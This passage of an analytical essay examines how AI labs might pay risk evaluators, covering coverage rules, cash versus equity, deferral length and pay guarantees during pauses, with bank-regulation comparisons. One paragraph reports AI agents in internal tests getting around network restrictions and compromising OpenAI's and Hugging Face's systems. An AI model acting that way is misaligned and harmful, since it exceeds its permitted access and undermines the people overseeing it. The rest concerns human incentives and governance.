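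It may be hard to tell who belongs in which group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Ten companies scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But nine scored 25% or less on saying who owns the risks, and eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer.

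Anthropic did best on that last point, with 75%, because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant training and deployment decisions. The officer also oversees how the company carries out its framework, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether the job is to make decisions or to challenge them. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. The group's members therefore look like risk evaluators, while Anthropic's officer looks like a decision maker who also does some evaluation. These scores measure only what companies have published, and their internal documents may be clearer.

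### Why an earnings test works badly

In a lab with 3,000 staff, the top 0.3% of earners is nine people. The bank test applies to each legal entity separately and rounds up, so OpenAI's UK arm, with 110 staff, would have to consider one person.

Most of the nine would probably be executives whom the role tests already cover. The others might be star researchers who joined that year with huge grants and have no say over releases. A pay test can also miss the chief executive. Altman's pay of $76,001 in 2024 would put him near the bottom of OpenAI's pay list, although a test of authority would cover him.

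The test also ranks people by their pay for the previous year, which ignores the equity they built up earlier. An early engineer with $40 million in shares and a modest recent grant would rank low, despite having far more to lose from a delay than a well-paid newcomer. A lab could set a threshold for total equity instead, but where many engineers hold millions, a threshold low enough to include them would cover much of the company.

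Pay is also a poor guide to who can cause an incident or catch one early. The people who watch network traffic or configure a sandbox can be fairly junior. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

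A lab could still use the earnings test as banks do, to prompt a review of who belongs on the list. Writing down why each of nine people is or isn't on it takes little time and might reveal an informal decision maker whose influence doesn't show on the organisation chart.

### Three rules for a 3,000-person lab

Suppose the lab is choosing between a narrow, a middle and a broad rule. The headcounts below are guesses at how many employees each rule would cover. The cost column assumes that every covered employee wants an extra $30,000 a year to accept deferred pay and the risk of forfeiting it. The $30,000 is arbitrary, but UK banks do seem to have paid more to staff whose pay was deferred for longer.

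| Rule | Who it covers | People | Extra pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Executives and anyone who can approve a training run or release | 20 | $0.6 million |
| Middle | Those 20, plus risk evaluators and people who allocate compute, control weights, set up sandboxes or can halt jobs | 200 | $6 million |
| Broad | All staff | 3,000 | $90 million |

The narrow rule is cheap and covers the people with the most power, but it misses the security lead who leaves the weights exposed and the evaluator who tones down a worrying result. It may also have little effect on founders, whose existing shares can be worth so much that losing a year's award hardly matters. Executives could also avoid it by having a subordinate give formal approval, unless the lab copies the banks and counts everyone who votes on the decision.

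The middle rule covers most people who could cause or prevent a disaster through their position. It doesn't cover an ordinary engineer who switches off a monitor to make an experiment run faster. People will also argue about who is covered, and some good people may turn down a covered role. A lab that struggles to hire risk evaluators needs to make the job at least as attractive as building models, so it may have to pay them more than the $30,000 assumed here.

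The broad rule misses nobody, but most of its cost goes on people who have almost no influence on whether a model is safe. A recruiter or an accountant could lose pay over a decision they could not have affected.

The best starting point seems to be the middle rule plus a short conduct clause in everyone's equity terms. The clause would let the lab cancel unvested units if an employee hid a failed test or deliberately bypassed a safeguard. It would cover the engineer who switched off the monitor, and the lab would not have to defer any more of the other 2,800 employees' pay. Banks similarly have some general duties on pay policy that apply to all staff and much stricter rules for material risk takers.

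### The free-rider problem

A broad scheme has a further weakness if it penalises everyone for a joint failure. Suppose *N* people work on a model, and each can take extra care at a personal cost of *c*. If they all do so, the chance of a serious failure falls by *D*. If everyone's care matters equally, one person's care lowers the chance by only *D* / *N*. After a failure, the lab cancels *F* of each person's pay. On money alone, taking care is worthwhile only if

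*F* × *D* / *N* > *c*

Suppose that extra care takes $5,000 worth of each person's time a year, and that if everyone took it, the chance of failure would fall from 10% to 5%. The penalty is the example employee's entire original grant of $2.4 million.

| People who share the penalty | Effect of one person's care on the chance of failure | Expected saving to that person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 percentage points | $6,000 |
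| 200 | 0.025 percentage points | $600 |
| 3,000 | 0.0017 percentage points | $40 |

If the scheme covers 20 people, taking care is barely worthwhile for each of them. Above 24 people it isn't, even though each person stands to lose everything. To give all 3,000 staff enough reason to take care, the lab would have to threaten each of them with a loss of $300 million. Economists call this free-riding. Everyone would be better off if everyone took care, but each person gains by leaving it to the others.

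The incentive weakens even faster if the lab cuts a shared bonus pool by a fixed amount. A $48 million cut costs 20 people $2.4 million each, so the expected saving from taking care is the same $6,000 per person. If 200 people share the cut, it costs them $240,000 each, and the expected saving from taking care falls to $60 per person.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that everyone's care matters equally. If a security lead's care alone lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point, the expected saving is $24,000, well above the $5,000 cost. A scheme works best on people who each have a large effect on the risk, and the tests of role and authority are a rough way of finding them. People also take care for reasons other than money, which matters in companies with more than 24 employees, where the calculation implies that the financial incentive alone is too weak.

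### When to penalise a group

Some group penalties may still be justified, because colleagues often notice things that managers miss. An engineer who sees a teammate switch off a monitor may be able to prevent a failure with one short conversation, so this engineer's effect on safety is much larger than an equal share of the team's effect. A penalty on the whole team gives each member a reason to have that conversation.

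Group penalties also deal with failures that have no single culprit. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own each decision, but they accept that a complex failure cannot always be traced to one decision or person. The PRA tells banks to penalise individuals or groups, as appropriate, when a failure was collective or pervasive. Banks may do this by cutting the bonus pool of a business unit or the whole firm. In its supervisory statement, the PRA also expects banks to consider reducing the pay of people who knew about a failure, or should have known, and did not act.

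The obvious objection to a pay penalty on everyone who worked on a model is that it is unfair. An evaluator who argued against the release would lose as much as the executive who overruled them, and would get no reward for objecting.

Group penalties can also discourage people from reporting failures. If an employee reports a failure that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and the lab then cancels $240,000 of pay for each of 200 colleagues, the report costs those colleagues $48 million. Few people would find it easy to make such a report, and their colleagues would have a strong reason to talk them out of it.

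A lab can limit the damage by penalising only people who knew or should have known about the problem, and by sparing anyone who reported it or objected in writing before the decision. Staff could then object to everything to protect themselves, so the lab would have to ask for specific reasons.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people with too much personally at stake choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing very sick patients. At a lab, the defensive choice might be to delay, which may be fine for safety, but it could equally be to run only the standard tests and avoid looking for anything unexpected. Group penalties therefore seem best reserved for small teams that share control of something important, such as the few people who run a sandbox.

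### Naming the people responsible

In UK banking, the pay rules work alongside the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named managers responsible for specific areas. A similar arrangement at a lab would make it much easier to decide whose pay to put at risk.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something close to this, though they draw on bank supervision in general rather than the Senior Managers Regime. They want a lab to record, before each consequential decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided. The lab would also publish a map of who can stop a training run, a release or an agent, and who can override them. They argue that a lab could do this alone without slowing down, though three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. A lab with such a map could take most of its list of decision makers from it.

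It is less certain that naming people changes how they behave. In *Blame it on me*, a discussion of whether to extend the regime to online harms, Linklaters observes that UK finance had rules on individual accountability before and during the financial crisis. When it was written, regulators had concluded only one enforcement action since the new regime began in 2016. Many senior managers in an industry survey also said they rarely considered the regulatory consequences. The regime has apparently helped to change bank culture, but probably not mainly through fear of personal penalties. The main reason may be clearer responsibilities, in which case a lab could get some of the benefit without a new law.

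British regulators have considered a named role for AI only within finance. They consulted on giving one senior manager at each financial firm separate responsibility for AI, and the feedback was against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability*. Those firms use AI, and many departments within a firm may each run their own systems. The argument for making one person responsible is stronger at a lab, where one decision can release a model to everyone.

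Parliament has been selective about personal liability in technology. In April 2026, MPs backed criminal liability for senior executives whose companies fail to remove non-consensual intimate images, but rejected proposals to criminalise developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). A private member's bill would go further and have companies appoint designated AI officers, according to Chambers' *UK AI Bill Loading*.

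New York came close to requiring a named safety role. Its RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, required large developers to designate senior compliance personnel. The March 2026 amendment replaced this with a requirement to publish a framework covering internal governance, risk thresholds and other matters, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York copied the framework requirements from a California law that has applied since January 2026.

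The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give the regulator designated points of contact. A point of contact answers the regulator's letters and need not have any power over a model, so these names are of little use in deciding whom a pay scheme should cover. A lab that wants its pay terms to follow responsibility will have to name the responsible people itself and write each person's responsibilities into their award terms.

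## Replacing employer equity with cash or diversified assets

Once a lab knows who its risk evaluators are, it has to decide what to pay them in. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about risks from AI, proposed paying them in cash. His argument ran as follows:

1. Labs pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release.
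2. That equity will probably lose value if the lab stops building and releasing models.
3. Almost everyone whose job is to sound the alarm would therefore lose a large sum by sounding it.

The argument mostly holds up. Its second step is the weakest, because equity does reward staff for preventing a likely accident that would ruin the company. If the evaluator in the worked example held cash instead of equity, they would not lose $480,000 when the share price fell by 20%.

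An evaluator could also turn down equity without any change in company policy, but this would cut the example package from $900,000 to $300,000. If safety staff came under pressure to turn down equity and the engineers who build models did not, safety jobs would become less attractive, especially to researchers who care about safety but also want to be well paid. Replacing equity with cash or diversified assets makes sense only if total pay stays comparable.

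### Is a costly alarm more convincing?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the strongest objection he knew of to replacing evaluators' equity. If evaluators own as much stock as everyone else, they stand to lose a lot of money by raising an alarm that might shut the company down, so other people have more reason to believe them. Being paid like their colleagues also makes them ordinary employees, so colleagues are more likely to accept an expensive decision from them and less likely to see them as members of a rival "AI safety" tribe.

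As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Suppose also that evaluators with equity are reluctant to speak up, so they flag 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, while those paid in cash flag 90% of the dangerous models and 15% of the safe ones.

| | Evaluators with equity | Evaluators on cash |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
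| Safe models flagged | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Alarms that are correct | 57% | 40% |
| Unflagged models that are dangerous | 4.5% | 1.3% |

As the objection claims, an alarm is more credible when it comes from an evaluator who holds equity in the lab. But it is less reassuring when that evaluator raises no alarm, which is far more common. Cash looks better if managers investigate every alarm, while equity could look better if they ignore any alarm they think is probably false. Greenblatt likewise thought a key question was how much of the problem comes from evaluators failing to raise an alarm and how much from other people failing to take it seriously.

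The main reply to Greenblatt was that a lab should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that its response to a risk estimate doesn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much they sacrificed to give it. On this view, if personal sacrifice affects the outcome, the lab's risk management is already broken. Greenblatt agreed, but didn't expect labs to have working systems of this kind and thought choosing the right actions in advance was somewhat tricky.

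Given what he knew of the situation at AI companies, he still thought they should ideally pay evaluators in cash. He thought equity would be a good choice if every evaluator were an incorruptible altruist, although an alarm is a weaker signal from someone who is known not to care about money.

A lab can reduce tribalism between evaluators and other staff by offering both groups the same cash option. If several hundred engineers also choose it, taking cash no longer identifies someone as an evaluator.

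### How banks pay their control staff

Banks have long had a version of Scholl's rule. The Financial Stability Board's 2009 principles call for banks to pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and well enough to match the importance of the role.

Banks do not go as far as Scholl, however, and often pay senior control staff part of their bonus in the bank's own shares. This creates only a mild conflict, because one trading desk seldom determines the share price of a large bank. But evaluators at a company that does little except build frontier models are checking the source of nearly all its value, so paying them independently of what they oversee requires that they hold no company stock. Anthropic already has a board-level precedent in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees it describes as financially disinterested.

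The evidence that independent pay improves judgement is encouraging but indirect. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes the best experiment, which was run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the rechecks may have contributed as much to the improvement as the pay did.

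*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, based partly on the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. This does not prove that the pay helped, because careful banks may have chosen to give risk officers more status. But it suggests that a lab moving evaluators to cash should avoid giving them lower overall pay or status than other employees.

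Neither study tests what happens when control staff stop holding their employer's stock.

### What the change would cost

The example employee receives $600,000 of equity a year at the joining price. Replacing that with cash would cost $30 million a year for 50 evaluators and $600 million a year for 1,000 staff. In October 2026, before Anthropic's listing, Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

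| Staff who switch to cash | Cost per year | Share of $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 evaluators | $30 million | 0.02% |
| 1,000 technical staff | $600 million | 0.5% |
| All 5,300 staff | $3.2 billion | 2.4% |

These figures assume that everyone has the example grant. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, but also $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Even so, $600 million a year is less than 1% of revenue at that rate, so a lab of this size can easily afford to pay its evaluators in cash. OpenAI would have found a company-wide switch much harder in 2025, when stock-based pay was nearly half of its expected revenue.

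Evaluators may not accept a dollar of cash for a dollar of stock. If the share price tripled, a colleague's $2.4 million stock grant would be worth $7.2 million, while the evaluator's cash would still be $2.4 million. People who join a lab because they expect it to grow may want extra pay to give up the potential gain. Others would prefer the certainty of cash, particularly if they already own a lot of the stock.

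The equity employees already hold is a larger problem than new grants. Switching $600,000 a year to cash would barely affect the finances of someone with the average Anthropic stake of about $44 million. For long-serving staff, a lab also has to buy back the equity they already have or help them sell it.

### What each asset leaves the employee wanting

A lab can replace employer equity with several ordinary assets, without inventing a new security such as equity that pays only if AI turns out well. The table shows the loss on a $2.4 million holding in two cases. In the first, the employer alone delays a model and its shares fall 20%. In the second, the whole industry pauses and the shares of all labs and other AI-related companies fall 20%. The index fund is a broad stock-market fund with 30% of its value in AI-related companies, including 2% in the employer. The basket holds equal amounts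 of five labs, including the employer. All these percentages are assumptions.

| Asset | Loss if the employer delays alone | Loss if the industry pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's shares | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Cash | $0 | $0 |
| Index fund | $9,600 | $144,000 |
| Basket of five labs | $96,000 | $480,000 |

Cash is the most neutral option, although inflation reduces its value over a long deferral. An index fund protects better against inflation and gives employees a stake in the general economy, but it still gives them some reason to want AI companies to do well.

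If the employer's delay sends customers to its four rivals and their shares each rise 5%, the basket loses nothing, so the employee has no financial reason to care which lab is ahead. But the employee still loses the full $480,000 if the whole industry slows down. A basket would therefore suit a lab that worries mainly about racing its rivals, but not someone who has to judge whether anyone should build the next generation of models.

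The basket of shares has to include the employer's. Otherwise the evaluator would profit whenever the employer lost ground to its rivals, and colleagues would have good reason to distrust the evaluator's warnings. The basket would be awkward to put together, because OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly and Google DeepMind is a small part of Alphabet.

An employee could instead put their shares in a blind trust, where an independent manager can sell them and buy other assets without telling the employee what the trust holds. The employee knows the trust starts out with the employer's shares, so the conflict of interest remains until they can reasonably assume the manager has sold them. Requiring the manager to sell all the shares immediately would work better, but then there would be little reason to keep the new investments secret.

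A lab could also require evaluators to sell each share as soon as it vests. This prevents a large stake from building up but doesn't reduce their exposure to unvested units. The example employee would still lose $240,000 if the share price fell 20% after two years.

The lab can fix this by promising a dollar amount instead of a number of shares. Each month it would issue $50,000 worth of stock at the current price, and the employee would sell it the same day. That takes 500 shares at $100 each, or 625 at $80. The employee effectively receives cash, and the other shareholders bear the cost because they own a slightly smaller part of the company. This is useful for a lab that is short of cash, provided somebody is willing to buy the shares.

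Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's conflict of interest less than it appears to, and does not remove it. If the example employee had pledged 80% of the shares, as Anthropic's founders have, a 20% price fall would cost the employee $96,000 and the charity $384,000. An employee who cares a lot about the charity may want the price to rise just as much as before. The donations could do a great deal of good, which is an argument for accepting the conflict. Some people who worry about AI risk may be glad that safety-minded staff hold equity for this reason.

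For most evaluators, the choice is probably between cash and a broad index fund, with the fund better suited to money they will not receive for several years.

### After a listing

A public listing makes shares easier to sell, but risk evaluators often know things that could move the share price, such as a failed test that will delay a launch. Selling on that knowledge is insider trading, so the employees who most need to sell their stock may be the least free to do so.

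A preset sale plan, known in the US as a 10b5-1 plan, gets around this. Employees set the dates, amounts and prices of future sales while they have no inside information, and the sales go ahead whatever they learn later. Ordinary staff must wait 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and directors and executives must wait at least 90. An evaluator could adopt a plan soon after joining and sell every share as it vests.

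According to 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information in July 2026, Anthropic considered requiring all its staff to sell shares through fixed plans after its IPO. The company reportedly wanted to keep sharing information freely with employees without exposing them to insider-trading accusations, and spreading out their sales would also protect the share price. A rule this broad would be very unusual. Only 13% of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans. Anthropic's staff would also lose the freedom most employees of listed companies have to trade in the weeks after each earnings report.

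Anthropic had not made a final decision at the time of that report, and it is unclear whether the company adopted the idea. Later accounts of its terms by MarketWatch and EconoTimes describe the lock-up but mention no compulsory sale plans.

Anthropic let existing shareholders sell stock in its IPO. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had earlier reported that it was considering this. Each of the seven founders sold about $280 million of stock at $83 a share, according to Novaknown, and the later fall in the share price did not affect their proceeds.

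The same article by The Information said that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual. The company chose a staged lock-up that let staff start selling on the first day. Based on MarketWatch's figures, the releases up to 2 February total about 1.6 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the 15.5 billion under lock-up. Many staff will therefore still have most of their wealth in the company well into 2027.

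A long lock-up supports the share price but prolongs the conflict of interest. A lab about to list could ask its underwriters, the banks that run the offering, to exempt risk evaluators from it. If 50 evaluators each held the Anthropic average, their combined stake would be about 26 million shares, or 3% of the 857 million traded on the first day.

Once employees sell their stock and receive the cash, a lab normally can't apply malus, which means cancelling deferred pay before it is paid out. But a lab could sell an evaluator's shares early, put the proceeds in an index fund and release them only when the deferral period ends. The lab could then still cancel the award for misconduct, but the award would not give the evaluator a stake in the next launch.

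### Guaranteed pay during a pause

Even an evaluator with no equity has colleagues who own a lot of it. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that staff could stop a lab from pausing development under its own safety rules. The engineers who train frontier models tend to have high status and long-standing connections, and a sudden pause could leave them with little to do. They could resist together, as OpenAI's staff did when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, or join a rival lab and speed up its work. A lab that expects either response has a strong reason never to pause.

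The essay suggests that a lab warn staff when a pause looks likely within a year, perhaps using an internal prediction market, where employees bet on whether one will happen. The lab could also keep an up-to-date plan for moving people to other projects, and offer unhappy employees paid time off, for years if necessary. In the discussion that followed, one suggestion was to give every employee a "pause role", a research project or team to join if development stops. Another was to pay people mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, and to buy back the shares they already hold.

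A guarantee on new pay would be fairly cheap. Suppose the lab promises to top up each unit that vests during a formal pause to its price before the pause was announced. If the shares fall from $100 to $80, the example employee's 6,000 units for the year lose $120,000 in value. Covering 1,000 such employees would then cost $120 million a year, compared with $180 million for keeping 200 of them at home on full pay.

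No lab could sensibly extend the guarantee to all the equity its staff own. If the $232 billion of equity that Anthropic's staff hold fell by 20%, the loss would be about $46 billion. The guarantee therefore works best for recent hires and does little for early employees, who have the most to lose and often the most influence. Early employees would have to diversify instead, before a pause looked likely.

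Critics of the essay objected that a pausing lab gives up its lead and then spends its savings paying talented people not to work. Rivals could train new researchers or use AI to do the research. This is a good reason to doubt that guaranteed pay would hold back the rest of the industry for long, but it is a weaker objection to the more modest aim of letting a lab's managers pause work without losing half their staff. Moving people to safety research would make better use of the money than sending them home, and software companies reorganise large teams quite often.

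### The pressure that remains

An evaluator with no shares still has reasons to want the lab to keep growing. A successful lab can offer larger pay awards and more senior jobs, and its name looks better on a CV. An evaluator who hopes to move into model research later may also expect an equity grant there. The lab could commit to paying former evaluators in cash instead of equity for a year or two after such a move, though this would make people more reluctant to become evaluators.

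Replacing stock with cash does not change the risk of dismissal. If raising an alarm makes a new evaluator 10 percentage points more likely to lose a $2.4 million unvested award, the expected loss is $240,000, whether the award is in stock or cash. Loyalty can also discourage evaluators from raising an alarm, because they may believe in the company's mission and they work with people whose savings depend on the next release.

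Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't change the incentives of the executives who can overrule them. Taking equity away from executives as well may not be enough. Altman has no equity in OpenAI, and the company has still competed hard to release new models. That is only one case, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if he had owned a large stake.

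## Setting how much pay is deferred and for how long

Paying a risk evaluator in cash removes the reward for speed but doesn't penalise carelessness. Deferring part of their pay can penalise it, because the lab can cancel that part if it later finds they were careless. The lab has to defer enough money, for long enough, to outweigh what the employee gains by cutting corners.

### The deterrence condition

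On money alone, deferred pay deters an employee from cutting a corner if

*f* × *t* × *a* × *e* × *P* > *G*

- *f* is the chance that cutting the corner causes a failure that would not otherwise have happened.
- *t* is the chance that somebody finds the failure in time, before the pay vests.
- *a* is the chance that the lab then attributes the failure to this employee.
- *e* is the chance that the lab enforces the penalty instead of letting the matter go.
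- *P* is the pay at risk.
- *G* is the employee's private gain from cutting the corner, such as a bigger bonus.

Suppose the employee in the worked example would gain $10,000 by skipping a week of tests so that a model ships on schedule. Skipping the tests adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a serious failure. The lab finds 70% of failures in time, traces half of those to the right person and penalises half of the people it identifies. Skipping the tests therefore raises the employee's chance of being penalised by 1.75 percentage points, so the pay at risk must exceed about $571,000, or 57 times the gain, for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

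Raising any of the chances works as well as raising the pay. If the lab kept good enough records to trace every failure, the amount needed would halve to $286,000. If it could penalise the skipped tests themselves without waiting for a failure, *f* would drop out of the calculation and, with the other chances unchanged, about $57,000 would be enough.

Experience at banks suggests that attribution and enforcement are weak points, at least for senior people. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that in 80% of the failures where a bank applied malus to somebody, no senior manager lost any pay. Some of those managers may have done nothing wrong, but the regulator was concerned enough to propose a new rule requiring banks to consider people further up the management chain.

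### How long problems take to surface

The best data on *t* also come from UK banks. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, less than half of bad outcomes came to light within three years of the decision, and 70% did within four. A bank that released all deferred pay after three years would have paid it out before most bad outcomes came to light.

These figures are rough. Prudential Regulation Authority staff derived them from large banks' filings for 2018 to 2022 by matching two sets of reports and making assumptions, and the regulator calls the results indicative, not definitive. The figures also leave out problems that nobody has found yet, so the true share that surfaces within four years is probably lower.

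Some problems take much longer to surface. Between 2011 and 2017, UK banks faced fines and compensation bills for mis-selling payment protection insurance, a practice that had begun at least a decade earlier. A parliamentary commission on banking standards wanted regulators to make banks defer a substantial part of pay for up to ten years.

### Why the release dates matter

A lab can release deferred pay all at once or in tranches, parts that vest on separate dates. The table compares four equal yearly tranches with a single release at the end of year four. The yearly discovery shares are assumptions chosen to fit the regulator's two totals.

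| When the problem surfaces | Assumed share of problems | Still unvested, four tranches | Still unvested, single release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Year 2 | 15% | 75% | 100% |
| Year 3 | 15% | 50% | 100% |
| Year 4 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Later | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Average within reach | | 40% | 70% |

Tranches work badly because they leave the least money at risk in the fourth year, when the most problems surface. In the example of the skipped tests, a lab using tranches would need to defer $1 million instead of $571,000. The UK rules allow equal yearly tranches. If a bank uses them, it could still withhold, on average, only about £187,000 of the £468,000 it must defer from a £1 million bonus.

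Spreading the tranches over more years helps less than one might expect. If a further 10% of problems surfaced in each of years five and six, six equal yearly tranches would leave 55% within reach, which is still less than a single release after four years would leave.

If all the deferred pay is released on a single date, an employee who discovers their own mistake a month earlier has a strong reason to keep quiet until the money arrives. Releasing half at the end of year three and half at the end of year four would weaken that incentive and leave about 58% within reach.

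The lab can cancel more pay once an employee has several unvested awards. Suppose it defers $200,000 a year, a third of the example employee's equity, and can cancel any unvested award regardless of when the misconduct happened, as UK banks can. After four years, the employee always has $800,000 at risk if each award vests all at once, or $500,000 if it vests in tranches. A problem that surfaces in year six can then still cost the employee money if they still work there.

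If the employee leaves, no new awards replace the ones that vest. On the same assumptions, someone with $800,000 outstanding who skips the tests and resigns at once has only $320,000 left to lose on average. Their expected loss is $8,000, compared with $20,000 for someone who stays. If employees gain $10,000 by skipping the tests, the scheme deters only those who plan to stay.

### Ordinary vesting is not safety deferral

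The usual four-year equity grant already delays pay, but employees lose unvested units by leaving, not by causing harm.

The example grant can penalise an employee who acts on a safety concern more than one who hides a problem. Someone who resigns two years after joining, over a release they consider unsafe, loses 12,000 units, worth $1.2 million. A colleague who joined at the same time and has hidden a failed test loses nothing by staying, and keeps receiving 500 units a month.

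The amount at risk also shrinks at the wrong time. After 46 months, only 1,000 units remain unvested, so an employee who receives no further grants has only $100,000 at risk when they may have become senior enough to do serious damage.

To turn ordinary vesting into safety deferral, a lab would have to change two terms. It would need the right to cancel units for defined safety failures, and it would have to let people who leave keep their deferred pay on the original schedule, subject to the same right of cancellation. Many labs would resist the second change because it removes an incentive for staff to stay. They could instead keep the ordinary grant for retention and add a separate deferred award for safety.

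### Why longer deferral can backfire

If waiting gives problems more time to surface, a lab might be tempted to defer pay for ten years. The trouble is that employees value distant pay less, so somebody has to bear the cost of the delay. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, model this trade-off for a bank. They assume that:

- A manager makes one hidden choice at the start, about how much effort to put into managing risk. More effort lowers the bank's risk of failing at every later date.
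- Shareholders learn about that effort only by seeing whether the bank survives.
- The manager does not mind risk as such, but discounts future pay more heavily than shareholders do. The manager's pay cannot fall below zero.
- Shareholders write the contract. They expect taxpayers to cover part of the cost of a failure, so they want less care than would be best for society.

Without regulation, these shareholders pay no salary. They promise to pay a bonus on a single later date if the bank has survived until then. They can get more effort by making the bonus larger or by paying it later. Paying later works because longer survival is better evidence of good risk management.

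In the simplest case, a bank's risk of failing stays constant over time and the manager has no attractive job offers elsewhere. The best deferral period is then 1/*g* years, where *g* is the gap between the manager's yearly discount rate and the shareholders'. This is four years if the gap is 25 percentage points and ten years if it is 10 points. Managers with better outside offers should be paid sooner.

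Next, a regulator requires a longer wait than shareholders would choose. Shareholders can change the rest of the contract in response, so the rule works like a tax on them. It makes the bank safer only if it adds more to the cost of contracts that ask for little care than to the cost of those that ask for a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues reach three results:

- A moderate requirement increases care if managers have good outside offers. Those offers fix how much the whole package must be worth, so shareholders who want more care already have to pay later. The rule therefore raises the cost only of contracts that ask for less care.
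- If managers have poor outside offers, a moderate requirement can increase or reduce care, depending on how evidence about their effort builds up over time.
- A very long requirement always backfires. More care takes a larger bonus, and a larger bonus costs more to delay, so shareholders end up asking for less care than they would have done with no rule at all.

When the required wait is too long, shareholders also replace some of the bonus with salary, which malus on bonuses cannot reduce. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that longer deferral may have led banks to make more of their pay fixed, and cited this as a reason for shortening the deferral period.

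AI researchers have very good outside offers, so labs are probably in the more favourable case. That might change if every lab adopted deferral, because rivals' offers would then be worth less to staff. The model also concerns a rule imposed on unwilling shareholders. A board that chooses deferral because it wants staff to take more care has less reason to undo it, so the warning applies mainly to boards that adopt it under outside pressure.

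The model's assumptions about failure fit labs less well. In the model, bad risk management is revealed only when the bank collapses, and the bank has one manager, so it is always clear who is responsible. An AI accident could do great harm without bankrupting the lab, and hundreds of people might have contributed to it. The model also doesn't give a general number of years at which deferral becomes too long, because that depends on discount rates and on how long problems take to discover, and nobody has measured either at labs.

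*Only Time Will Tell* (Inderst and Opp, 2019), a companion paper, finds that if employees dislike risk, the best contract spreads payments over several dates and sets a higher standard for the later ones. This is a reason to prefer tranches to a single release, and the comparison of 40% with 70% leaves it out. If employees don't mind risk, the best contract has at most two payment dates. When there are two, the early payment mainly matches outside offers and the late one provides the incentive. A lab could copy this two-date contract fairly easily by paying most of a package as usual and holding the rest for a single late release.

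### What a six-year wait costs

Suppose the lab defers $200,000 of the example employee's pay each year and keeps it in an index fund that returns 5% a year. An employee who discounts future money at 5% loses nothing by waiting. One who discounts at a higher rate, *d*, will want the award multiplied by ((1 + *d*) / 1.05)^*n* for a wait of *n* years. The table shows the extra pay this implies at assumed discount rates.

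| Employee's yearly discount rate | Extra pay for a four-year wait | Extra pay for a six-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $41,000 | $64,000 |
| 15% | $88,000 | $145,000 |
| 20% | $141,000 | $246,000 |

At a discount rate of 10%, a six-year wait for 200 covered staff would cost about $13 million a year, roughly double the $6 million estimated earlier for the middle rule on coverage. The earlier estimate was based on a premium of $30,000 per person, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 7.5%.

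If the employee also sees a 5% chance of losing the money unfairly, the premium for six years at a 10% discount rate rises from $64,000 to $78,000. Clear triggers and a fair process therefore save the lab money. Letting deferred pay earn a return saves even more. If the $200,000 earned nothing for six years, the premium would be $154,000, before allowing for unfair forfeiture. UK banks may now pay dividends or interest on deferred shares, after complaining that inflation eroded awards that earned neither.

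Some lab staff may have unusually high discount rates. A researcher who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years may see little value in money due in 2032. Others may be so wealthy that they hardly mind waiting, but the threat of losing the money probably matters less to them.

It may be cheaper to defer more money than to defer it for longer. If 90% of problems surface within six years, deferring $200,000 for six years leaves an average of $180,000 that the lab can still withhold when a problem surfaces. If 70% surface within four years, deferring $257,000 for four years gives the same average. At a 10% discount rate, the premium would be about $53,000 instead of $64,000. But the lab would have already paid out the money when problems surfaced in years five and six, so the longer deferral makes more sense for staff whose mistakes tend to stay hidden.

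### How long AI failures stay hidden

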